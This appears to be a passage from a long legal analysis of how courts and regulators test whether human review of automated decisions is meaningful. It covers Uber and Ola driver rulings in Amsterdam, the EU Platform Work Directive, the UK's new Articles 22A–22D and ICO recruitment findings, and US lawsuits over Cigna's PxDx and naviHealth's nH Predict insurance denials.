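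These rulings are easy to confuse with a different Amsterdam ruling from 2021, in which the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers, five from the United Kingdom and one from the Netherlands. International Employment Lawyer's *Uber to contest Dutch judgment reinstating drivers* reports that Uber meant to contest the ruling. The court gave judgment by default, without hearing Uber's side, so the ruling reveals little about how a court tests a claimed human review.

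### Who has to prove that the review was real

Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on the legal consequences of certain facts must prove those facts. Applied strictly, the rule would require a driver in London to prove that nobody in Krakow had properly examined his case, even though he has never met the employees there and cannot see their files.

The GDPR's accountability principle, in Articles 5(2) and 24, instead requires the controller to demonstrate compliance. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), the site of a law professor at Leiden, cite these provisions alongside Article 150 and raise but do not answer the question of whether the Uber judgment partly reversed the burden of proof.

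The judgment also fits a less drastic explanation. Dutch courts can expect a party that alone holds the relevant facts to contest a claim in detail, and can disregard a denial that is too general. On this view, the burden of proof stayed with the drivers, but Uber's answer was too general to count against them. The result for Uber was the same under both explanations, but the outcome would differ if a company produced detailed records, the driver disputed them, and the court was still unsure. The company would lose that case if the burden had shifted to it, and otherwise the driver would lose.

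The court did not list the records that would have satisfied it, but the gaps it identified suggest what a company should keep. Uber could have answered the point about qualifications by describing the employees' training and experience and showing that they were free to reject a signal. Evidence about the individual case would matter more. For the driver with the irregular trips, a convincing file would contain the original signal, the trips each employee opened, what the driver said about those trips, and each employee's reasons, with times that show whether the second employee judged the case separately from the first.

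Figures for the whole team would also help Uber. If the software had raised 1,000 fraud signals in a year and the team had dismissed 300 of them, it would be hard to dismiss the review as a token gesture. A high override rate is good evidence that the employees influence the outcome, which is what a court applying Article 22 needs to know, though it does not show that they catch the right errors. If the rate is low, the company has to rely on its individual files as evidence.

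Article 22 does not expressly require anyone to hear the driver before a decision, since the driver's right to express a point of view applies afterwards. The Court of Appeal nonetheless counted the lack of contact against Uber, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account, lists it among the facts of the case. Contact matters because trip data do not show a driver's reasons. A long detour looks the same in the data whether the driver wanted a higher fare or the police had closed the road. An employee who never asks the driver can confirm the detour, which the software had already established, but may be unable to learn why it happened. Hearing the driver is therefore strong evidence of a real review, although the judgment does not require it in every case. An employee who can see from the map that the road was closed can clear the driver without calling.

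### Which decisions fell under Article 22

The three judgments covered much more than account deactivations. Lomas lists ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings, "fraud probability scores" and account deactivations among the decisions that met the test. The parties disputed different conditions of the test for different decisions. Nobody at Uber approves each match between a passenger and a driver, so the question was whether a match significantly affects the driver. In 2021 the District Court had thought that it did not. Deactivations clearly had a significant effect, so the parties argued about the role of the staff in Krakow.

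The drivers in the Ola case started from a stronger position because the District Court had already found in 2021 that Ola made one kind of decision, deductions from drivers' earnings, without human involvement. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) described the resulting order to explain the logic behind the decision as the first of its kind from a Dutch court. According to WageIndicator, the appeal also covered Ola's fraud probability score, its "earning profile" of each driver and its allocation of rides. The Court of Appeal treated the fraud score as a decision, an approach later taken in SCHUFA.

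Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on all three judgments, that the Court of Appeal refused one driver's request in the deactivation case. The drivers were asking for information under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. The court held that this right covers only decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The decision about that driver fell outside this category, so the driver received no explanation. The dispute over the Krakow team therefore determined whether the drivers would learn anything about the software.

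Metikoš thinks the narrow reading is defensible, but that the text doesn't require it. The provision refers to automated decision-making, including the kind described in Article 22, and requires meaningful information "at least in those cases". The court took "those cases" to mean the ones in Article 22, but the words can also refer to automated decision-making in general. The Austrian data protection authority granted a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers that approach because a person can have just as much interest in an explanation when software played a crucial part and a human took the final step.

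Where the right did apply, the court required Uber to disclose the factors it had taken into account and their respective weights at an aggregate level, and Ola to provide enough information for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies invoked trade secrets, but the court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because they could protect their secrets while disclosing part of the information.

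### Penalties, a record fine and a new claim

On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had failed to carry out the order for two of the drivers, one in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, rising by €4,000 a day with no upper limit, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review but nothing meaningful about the factors or the profiling. It still argued that people had made the decisions, a point it had already lost, and that disclosure would endanger its security and trade secrets. The judge thought that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

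In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, gives the reason as a "complete absence of human intervention". The finding covers temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivation for low customer ratings. It does not cover permanent deactivation for fraud, the kind of decision Uber had said its Krakow team reviewed, so the fine neither confirms nor contradicts the 2023 judgment on that point.

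Uber rejects the finding. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Even if both statements are true, a later review does not turn the temporary blocks into human decisions. A better argument for the company is that a short suspension does not significantly affect a driver, but its strength depends on how many days' income the driver lost. The parties directly contradict each other on ratings, because Uber denies ever automating a permanent deactivation. It also says that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Uber has appealed and that the authority says the conduct has stopped.

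A collective action now challenges decisions that no human reviews. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a 2026 Rechtspraak court document, a foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 when its systems set drivers' pay for each ride and decide who is offered it. The foundation argues that none of the exceptions applies. Uber says two employees reviewed every deactivation, but it could not have an employee review every ride. A ruling for the foundation would therefore raise the question of whether automated decisions are necessary under the contract exception much more sharply than the fraud cases did.

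### The Platform Work Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work regulates these decisions directly. It protects people who work through digital platforms in the EU, and its rules on automated systems generally cover the self-employed as well as employees. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. It therefore covers temporary blocks as well as final closures. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10(5) has no exception for contracts or consent.

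The rest of Article 10 concerns the system as a whole. At least every two years, a platform must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how individual decisions that its systems take or support affect the people who work through it. It needs enough staff with the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override automated decisions, and it may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing it. If they find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a repetition, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

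The protection against dismissal may not cover every reviewer who needs it. By its wording, it applies to staff charged with oversight and evaluation, and a platform could argue that an employee who handles individual fraud signals has a different job. Article 10(5) also does not describe the human who must take the decision, so a platform might claim to satisfy the provision with two employees who confirm every signal without reading it. A court would probably reject that argument for the reasons the Amsterdam court gave, but it would again have to find out what the employees had done.

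Article 11 requires the platform to explain any decision that an automated system took or supported, and to provide a contact person with whom the worker can discuss the facts and reasons. This closes the gap that Metikoš criticised, since a worker no longer has to prove that the decision was solely automated before learning how it was made. If the platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

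Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. In a state that has not done so, a driver cannot normally enforce these articles against a private company and still depends mainly on Article 22. The directive applies only to work performed in the EU, so it does not help the London drivers who brought most of the Amsterdam claims.

The company staff who reviewed the drivers' cases did not belong to a regulated profession, so no outside body licensed them, set a standard for their judgement or could discipline them for approving a closure they had not examined. This helps to explain why the court asked about their qualifications. A hospital can use a public register to show that the nurse who reviews an alert is qualified, but it would still have to show that she looked at the patient.

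## Recruiters in the United Kingdom and the new Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but in 2025 Parliament replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions (Erskine-Fox, 2026, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). UK employers may now let software alone reject a job candidate in many situations where Article 22 would have stopped them, but they must inform the candidate and have a person intervene if she asks. These duties apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the rejection, and the regulator's research suggests that many employers misjudge whether anybody was.

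### What the 2025 Act changed

Article 22A, inserted by section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The EU authorities had reached much the same test in their WP251 guidance by interpreting the word "solely", but the UK test is now in legislation. The Act does not define "meaningful" and requires only that anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. As before, the rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which normally include the rejection of a job application.

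An employer no longer needs one of the three grounds in Article 22 (contract, law or explicit consent) to automate the rejection of a candidate, unless the decision involves special-category data. The employer still needs a lawful basis for processing the data, but this can now be its own legitimate interests, provided that it assesses the effect on candidates. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

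Article 22B still restricts solely automated decisions based even partly on special-category data. An employer can make such a decision if the candidate has explicitly consented to the processing of all the data used to make it. If she consents to the analysis of a video interview that reveals a disability, but the software also uses a former employer's reference without her consent, the employer can't rely on this condition. The decision is also allowed if it is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, but in either case the processing must meet the GDPR's test of substantial public interest. Article 22B separately bars solely automated decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a new lawful basis for pre-approved public-interest purposes that doesn't require the controller to assess the effect on the people concerned.

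When a solely automated decision is lawful, Article 22C requires the employer to give the candidate information about the decision and to let her make representations about it, obtain human intervention, and contest it. The last three safeguards correspond to the rights in the old Article 22(3). Article 22C does not expressly require the human intervention to be meaningful. Elsewhere, the same Act lets the police omit the safeguards for a decision when they need an exemption, for instance to protect an investigation, but only if they reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". An employer might argue from this difference that a brief second look is enough for a job applicant. A court would probably reject that argument, since a token review would leave the applicant with no effective way to contest the decision.

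Article 22D allows the Secretary of State to make regulations specifying when human involvement does, or does not, count as meaningful. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them. The regulations may add to the safeguards but may not amend Article 22C. That limit protects candidates less than it seems to, because if ministers declared that a manager's click on a ranked list was meaningful involvement, the resulting rejections would not be solely automated and Article 22C would not apply to them. Ministers could also declare that such a click never counts as meaningful involvement.

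The Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall under the equivalent rules only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. An approve button that officers always press without thinking might well take a decision outside those rules. Under Article 22A, the opportunity is not enough, because somebody has to be involved in taking the decision.

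### What the ICO found when it looked at recruitment

On 31 March 2026 the ICO published *Recruitment Rewired*, a report on how employers use automated tools to hire. Its evidence came from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026).

Many of the tools profile candidates by giving them a "fit" score. The software analyses each candidate's written application or skills test and scores the candidate on features that the recruiter has chosen and weighted, such as being adaptable or resourceful. The employers generally told the ICO that they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. Most therefore regarded their tools as decision support.

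The ICO disagreed. It concluded in *Meaningful human involvement*, the report's chapter on the subject, that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. In some cases, nobody intervened in those candidates' rejections.

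This evidence shows only what managers probably did, but it undermines the employers' claims, because an employer that says its managers review everyone should be able to show it. It is weaker as a measure of how common the practice is, since the ICO examined only a selection of employers. For a broader picture, the ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human-resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. That figure includes only people who knew they were automating and said so, whereas most employers in the ICO's study thought they were not.

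Tech Times reports that the ICO wrote to 16 organisations that it thought were probably breaking the rules, and that they agreed to act on its recommendations. The ICO can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The red, amber and green candidates

The ICO illustrates its finding with a manager whose software marks each candidate red, amber or green. She can open every candidate's answers, and her training taught her to review all the scores. In practice, she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that they are therefore solely automated.

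Suppose that 200 people apply and the manager has eight interview places.

| Score | Candidates | What the manager does | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 40 | Reads each file for five minutes and invites 7 people | 33, with meaningful involvement |
| Amber, opened | 20 | Reads each file for four minutes and invites 1 person | 19, with meaningful involvement |
| Amber, unopened | 40 | Rejects them all on the score | 40, solely automated |
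| Red | 100 | Glances at each for five seconds and rejects them all | 100, solely automated |

The employer could truthfully report that a manager spent almost five hours on the applications, or about 86 seconds per candidate. It could add that she rejected 33 people whom the software had rated green, which looks like independent judgement. A reader could not tell from either figure that 140 of the 192 rejected candidates got no real review. Those 140 people are entitled to the safeguards in Article 22C, but the 52 whose files she read are not.

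The Act's wording supports judging each decision separately, because Articles 22A and 22C refer to a significant decision "in relation to a data subject", meaning one person. A manager's careful reading of one candidate's file does not help another candidate who is rejected. Binns and Veale made this point about hiring in several stages, and the ICO's example extends it to a manager who handles all the applications herself on a single screen.

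The manager in the example may be diligent and have full authority, but she can fill all eight interview places from the 40 green candidates without opening a red file. Each red file she opens takes time from candidates who, according to the software, are more likely to suit the job. The colours therefore determine where she looks before she has formed a view. How strong this effect is in practice is a question for experiments. If the software wrongly marks a good candidate red, she will probably never find out, because she would have to read the file to notice. The employer will not notice either, since it has good interviewees and no record of the person it missed.

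The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who uses a tool that ranks candidates on their interview answers. The recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, has other material such as CVs, then decides whether each candidate progresses. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, so the safeguards do not apply.

The ICO does not specify how many minutes separate a glance from a full reading. That is sensible, because a red candidate who left every answer blank needs only a glance. If she wrote two pages, the manager learns little from a glance beyond the colour. Without a figure, however, an employer with thousands of applicants will find it hard to know how much reading is enough.

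### The tests in the draft guidance

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on the same day as the recruitment report. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, it gives five criteria for a reviewer:

- She assesses the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
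- She has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- She takes into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The manager in the example has the authority to override the rejection of any red candidate, and she may well have the training. Her review fails to meet the criteria because she does not assess the red candidates or take their answers into account. An employer therefore cannot meet the criteria just by giving its managers a dashboard, a job title and an override button. The ICO wants the reviewer to apply the criteria in each decision she makes about a person, and the organisation to record how she was involved.

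Spot checks do not satisfy this requirement. If the manager in the example opened one in ten of the 140 neglected files, 14 more people would get a review and 126 would still get none. An employer can still use spot checks to find out whether its software rejects good candidates, but they do not change the status of the rejections that nobody checked.

As in the EU, meaningful human involvement must come before the decision takes effect. The ICO therefore treats a bank's automated credit limits as lacking such involvement if staff look at a case only when the customer challenges it.

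The ICO does not count designing the software as human involvement in a decision, because design takes place long before the software assesses any candidate and so cannot alter a specific outcome. Employers might object that the hiring managers and psychologists who choose and weight the features it scores are already involved, and these people may have more influence over who gets hired than any manager who reviews scores on a screen. But a psychologist who gives "resourceful" a high weight cannot notice that the software has misread one applicant's answer about caring for a sick parent, even though her choice affects every score. An employee who merely types the candidate's data into the system does not count as involved either.

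The objection is stronger when a person has set a simple rule. In the ICO's view, software makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. When a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the system that refuses other cards is applying a human decision. By the same reasoning, an employer's software could reject everyone without a lorry licence from a lorry-driving job, and the person who set the requirement would have made the decision. This reasoning does not cover a rule that rejects everyone with a fit score below 60, because even though a person chose the threshold, the result depends on the software's evaluation of each candidate.

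The statutory reference to profiling also counts against fit scores. The ICO says profiling is often so complex that reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge the result. For example, a manager can't check a score of 62 per cent for adaptability as easily as she can check whether an applicant has a licence.

One of the ICO's examples sets a rather low standard. A clocking-in system flags an employee as late a certain number of times, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO describes this as meaningful involvement without mentioning whether the manager asked the employee why he was late. The fifth criterion likewise refers to the data behind the decision, while WP251 also expected a reviewer to consider other factors. A manager could meet the criterion by carefully rereading a record that omits the reason for the lateness. The guidance would protect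 people better if the ICO expected reviewers to look beyond the system's data whenever those data are unlikely to explain what happened.

### Neither the final guidance nor the code has appeared

The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. ICO's *Technology*, a list of guidance in preparation, gives winter 2026 as the due date for the final version, while an earlier edition gave spring 2026. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions and existing powers, as announced in DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still called the regulator's guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026), the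 report also repeats that a decision with some human involvement can still fall under the rules. As of December 2026, employers have only the Act and the draft to work from.

Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026). Courts will have to take it into account in relevant proceedings, as will the ICO when it enforces the law. The draft guidance has no such status, so an employer could still persuade a court that the ICO's reading of "meaningful" is too strict.

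### Does the reform encourage token review?

The Government presented the reform as a "more permissive framework" for solely automated decisions (quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*). One argument for the reform is that it makes the law clearer. The statute now tells an employer that human involvement must be meaningful, and the employer does not have to ask whether automation is "necessary" for a contract with someone it has not yet hired. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) makes a similar claim for the ICO's updated guidance. It describes the update as clarifying concepts that the Act introduced or refined, including the solely automated decision, and sets the benefits against costs such as the time organisations spend learning the guidance.

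The reform also lets employers automate decisions openly and lawfully, which they often could not do under the old article. The ICO lets them choose between meaningful involvement in every decision about every candidate and solely automated decisions with the safeguards. The employer with 140 neglected files would need more than nine hours to read them at four minutes each. If it instead sent those candidates the required information, and ten of them asked for a reconsideration that took 20 minutes, the work would take a little over three hours.

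The main criticism is that falsely claiming review takes less effort than either reviewing properly or providing the safeguards. An employer that calls the manager's glance a review spends no more time on the red candidates and gives them none of the safeguards. The reform has reduced this incentive but not removed it. The incentive was stronger under Article 22 because a successful claim of human review also avoided the prohibition.

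The ICO's evidence dates from before the new articles took effect, so it shows that the stricter rule had not prevented token review, but not whether the practice will now become more or less common. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) summarises the study as finding that many organisations claimed human review, which would take them outside the restrictions, when the review was often inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied. Wilson and colleagues had inferred a similar practice from the law without documenting it. But most of the employers appear to have believed their own claims, and clearer guidance is more likely to change the behaviour of mistaken employers than of those evading the rules.

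A more serious drawback of the reform affects candidates whose employers comply with it. Under the old article, an employer that had no ground for automation needed a person to consider the candidate before rejecting her. It may now reject her first and wait for her to object. Candidates' protection therefore depends heavily on what employers tell them. Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO considers general information, or a reference to another company's privacy policy, unlikely to be enough.

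Dechert also notes that the EU has not loosened its restrictions on automated recruitment. An employer hiring in both London and Dublin may therefore let software alone reject the London applicants, subject to the safeguards, but still needs an Article 22 exception to do the same in Dublin. The EU's data protection authorities have chosen automated recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. Under both sets of rules, an employer that says a manager made the decision will need evidence that she read the rejected candidates' files.

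## Doctors who sign insurance denials in the United States

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds, state law or the insurer's own policy often requires a licensed doctor to make the decision. That doctor has more relevant training than a hiring manager or Uber's staff in Krakow, and could lose their licence. Patients have nevertheless brought class actions against Cigna and UnitedHealth, claiming that software made the decisions. Neither case has gone to trial, but company documents, former employees and court papers reveal much about how each insurer organised the work. Cigna's doctors reportedly had almost no time for each case and did not open the files. At naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, staff reportedly risked their jobs if they departed from the software's forecast.

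### What the doctor's signature is supposed to guarantee

Utilisation review is insurers' term for checking whether a test, an operation or a stay in a nursing home is medically necessary, meaning roughly that it suits the patient's condition and meets accepted standards of care. The insurer can check before treatment (prior authorisation), during it (concurrent review) or after the bill arrives (retrospective review). Depending on the timing, a wrong refusal can prevent treatment, cut a stay short or leave the patient to pay the bill.

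In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that many states require an insurer's doctors to review claims before the insurer rejects them for medical reasons. Regulators said they expected these doctors, known as medical directors, to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their own expertise.

Federal law requires less of many employers' health plans. Regulations under ERISA, the federal statute on employee benefits, require a plan to consult a suitably trained health professional when a patient appeals against a denial based on medical judgement, but not when the plan first denies the claim. The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so a patient cannot win just by showing that a denial was solely automated. She has to point to a plan document that promised a doctor's decision or an insurance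 law that required one.

These requirements generally apply only to denials. An insurer can let software approve a claim without a doctor reviewing it, because the patient gets what she asked for.

### Cigna: 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

Refusing a claim used to require a nurse to screen it and a medical director to review it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna saved money by paying claims for cheap tests.

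In 2010, Cigna brought in Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, to find savings. His team listed the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. The system became known as PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and marks the claim for denial if the list does not contain that combination. According to former employees, medical directors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

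Internal documents that ProPublica reviewed show that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Only a few of the reviews could have been careful, because spending two minutes on just one claim in a hundred would have taken up all 100 hours.

Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, handled 121,000 in the first two months of 2022, and two colleagues handled more than 80,000 and 63,000. Former Cigna doctors said the figures were for denials, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about them. Spending five minutes on each of Dopke's cases would have taken about 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for more than thirty doctors.

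The savings depended on the doctors not reading the files. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had until then paid for without review. Its officials expected this to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. If an ordinary review cost a few hundred dollars, reading each file would have cost more than denying the claim saved.

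Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that the reviews take place after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. That is true of the treatment under review, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill may hesitate before having the next test.

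Muney defended the system more openly, saying that nobody reviewed the PxDx denials individually, that the list identified care Cigna had a right to refuse, and that opening every file would mean hiring many more doctors. A good list might catch useless tests more consistently than tired reviewers would. But if the list is good enough to decide alone, an insurer could say so and try to persuade regulators to allow it, instead of using a doctor's signature, which patients take to mean that a doctor considered their case.

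Nick van Terheyden's claim shows how a list can lead to a wrong denial. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter signed by Dopke. Van Terheyden, himself a physician, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records did not show a previous deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor's letter referred to the patient's records, but he expected them to document a deficiency before the test that would diagnose it. Access to records is evidently not enough if the reviewer applies a bad criterion.

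### How routing decides what a doctor sees

PxDx sorted claims before any doctor was involved. Claims with an accepted combination could go straight to payment, and the others went to a medical director as proposed denials. ProPublica could not establish how many claims were in each group.

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims for a test, and 9,000 match its list of accepted diagnoses. Of the other 1,000, the insurer should refuse 900 and pay 100, because a clinic entered the wrong code, for example, or a patient has a rare condition that the list omits. A doctor who reads all 1,000 files can find many of those 100 patients. If she sees only the codes, she can't tell them from the other 900, since none of the codes match the list. She also has reason to assume that any claim that reaches her doesn't deserve payment.

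The red, amber and green scores in the ICO's recruitment example steered the manager away from the candidates the software had rejected. An insurer's routing does the opposite and sends the doctor only the cases the software proposes to reject. This is a sensible use of her time, because those are the cases in which an error would harm the patient. But because she never sees the claims the software approved, she can't compare them with the denials and notice, for instance, that the software treats two similar conditions differently.

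A denied claim reached a second reviewer only if the patient appealed. Cigna estimated in one document that 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 15,000 of the 300,000 denials would get a second review, and no doctor at the insurer would have opened the patient's file in the other 285,000 cases. Former employees said many patients would simply pay because the bills were typically for a few hundred dollars. Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had not worked on PxDx, said that from a cost perspective it made sense to deny all the claims and see which came back on appeal.

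### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's article. Their plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because the patients themselves said that doctors were using PxDx to deny the claims.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna was in effect reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he held that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. He assumed, without deciding, that he should defer to Cigna's interpretation of its own plan, but still found this interpretation an abuse of discretion.

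The patients also relied on section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, under which only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did review the claims. The judge doubted that they could even oversee the algorithm in the alleged 1.2 seconds. He therefore interpreted a law about who may deny care as requiring that person to take some part in the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had similarly declined to take Uber's description of its two reviewers at face value.

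But the Amsterdam court ruled on evidence, whereas Judge Drozd was deciding whether the case could continue. At that stage, a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. He did not decide whether Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, or whether PxDx made the decisions.

The judge did consider evidence on one point, and it helped Cigna. One of the company's medical officers swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the policy applied, and that no such letters existed for three of the six plaintiffs. Those three had no contrary evidence, so they lost their claims about PxDx. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. A patient who suspects that software denied her claim can therefore lose before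 any court examines the software, because the insurer holds the records that would show how it handled the claim.

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using the PxDx "claim review process" to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In admitting this, Cigna did not concede that software made the decisions, because it can say that the process includes its doctors.

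By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) with Cigna, filed on 24 August, reports that the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses. The parties were coordinating this work with *Snyder*, a Connecticut class action over PxDx. They proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a wider class of patients. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

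ProPublica does not report that Cigna forbade its doctors to open a file or approve a claim, so the doctors may well have had the authority to disagree. The evidence so far suggests that they lacked the time to use that authority and did not see patients' records.

### naviHealth: a forecast with a target attached

UnitedHealth's case concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people entitled to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled Americans. Many patients leave hospital too weak to go home and spend some weeks in a nursing home for rehabilitation. naviHealth managed this care for several insurers, using a tool called nH Predict. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) explains that the software assessed a patient's mobility and cognitive capacity and predicted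 their medical needs, length of stay and discharge date.

Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in 2023. In one case they describe, it predicted a stay of 16.6 days for a woman named Walter. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that figure in asserting that she had recovered enough to no longer meet Medicare's criteria. Her insurer was Security Health Plan, a naviHealth customer, not UnitedHealth.

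A model trained on past nursing home stays predicts when patients leave, which may differ from when they are ready to leave. Futurism quotes Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, making this point to STAT. He said that some patients leave because their money or insurance runs out, and the algorithm learns from those stays too. A forecast can still help a nursing home plan its beds, and a doctor may reasonably ask why a patient needs longer than similar patients.

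naviHealth then gave its staff a target. Case managers, who follow patients through rehabilitation, first had to keep stays within 3 per cent of the days that the software projected, and later within 1 per cent. Futurism dates the first target to 2022 and the second to 2023. According to STAT's *Denied by AI*, employees who did not keep almost exactly to the predictions risked dismissal.

For a forecast of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. But STAT describes the target as an overall one, so a case manager may have been able to let one patient stay longer if others left sooner. If she had 50 patients with forecasts of 20 days each, the forecasts would total 1,000 days, and she could exceed that by 10. One patient who needed 10 extra days would use up the whole allowance. To stay within the target, she could then extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's, regardless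 of what either needed.

The target would also spoil any later check of the forecast. If staff end stays on the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate because the staff followed them.

The company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' summary of the series. Those employees evidently knew something about their patients beyond the forecast but lacked the authority to act on it, so access to information was not the main problem. The published accounts are less clear about why the doctors deferred. They may have feared for their own jobs, or they may have trusted the forecast, which would be automation bias.

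naviHealth and UnitedHealth dispute this picture. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company did not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and both companies told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. That could be true of the software's formal role. A forecast still has a strong influence on a decision if employees can lose their jobs for departing from it, so the reply is convincing only if the target did not exist or did not affect decisions about coverage.

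### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and living patients joined the case later. The original *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the 1 per cent target deliberately limited employees' discretion to deviate from the forecast.

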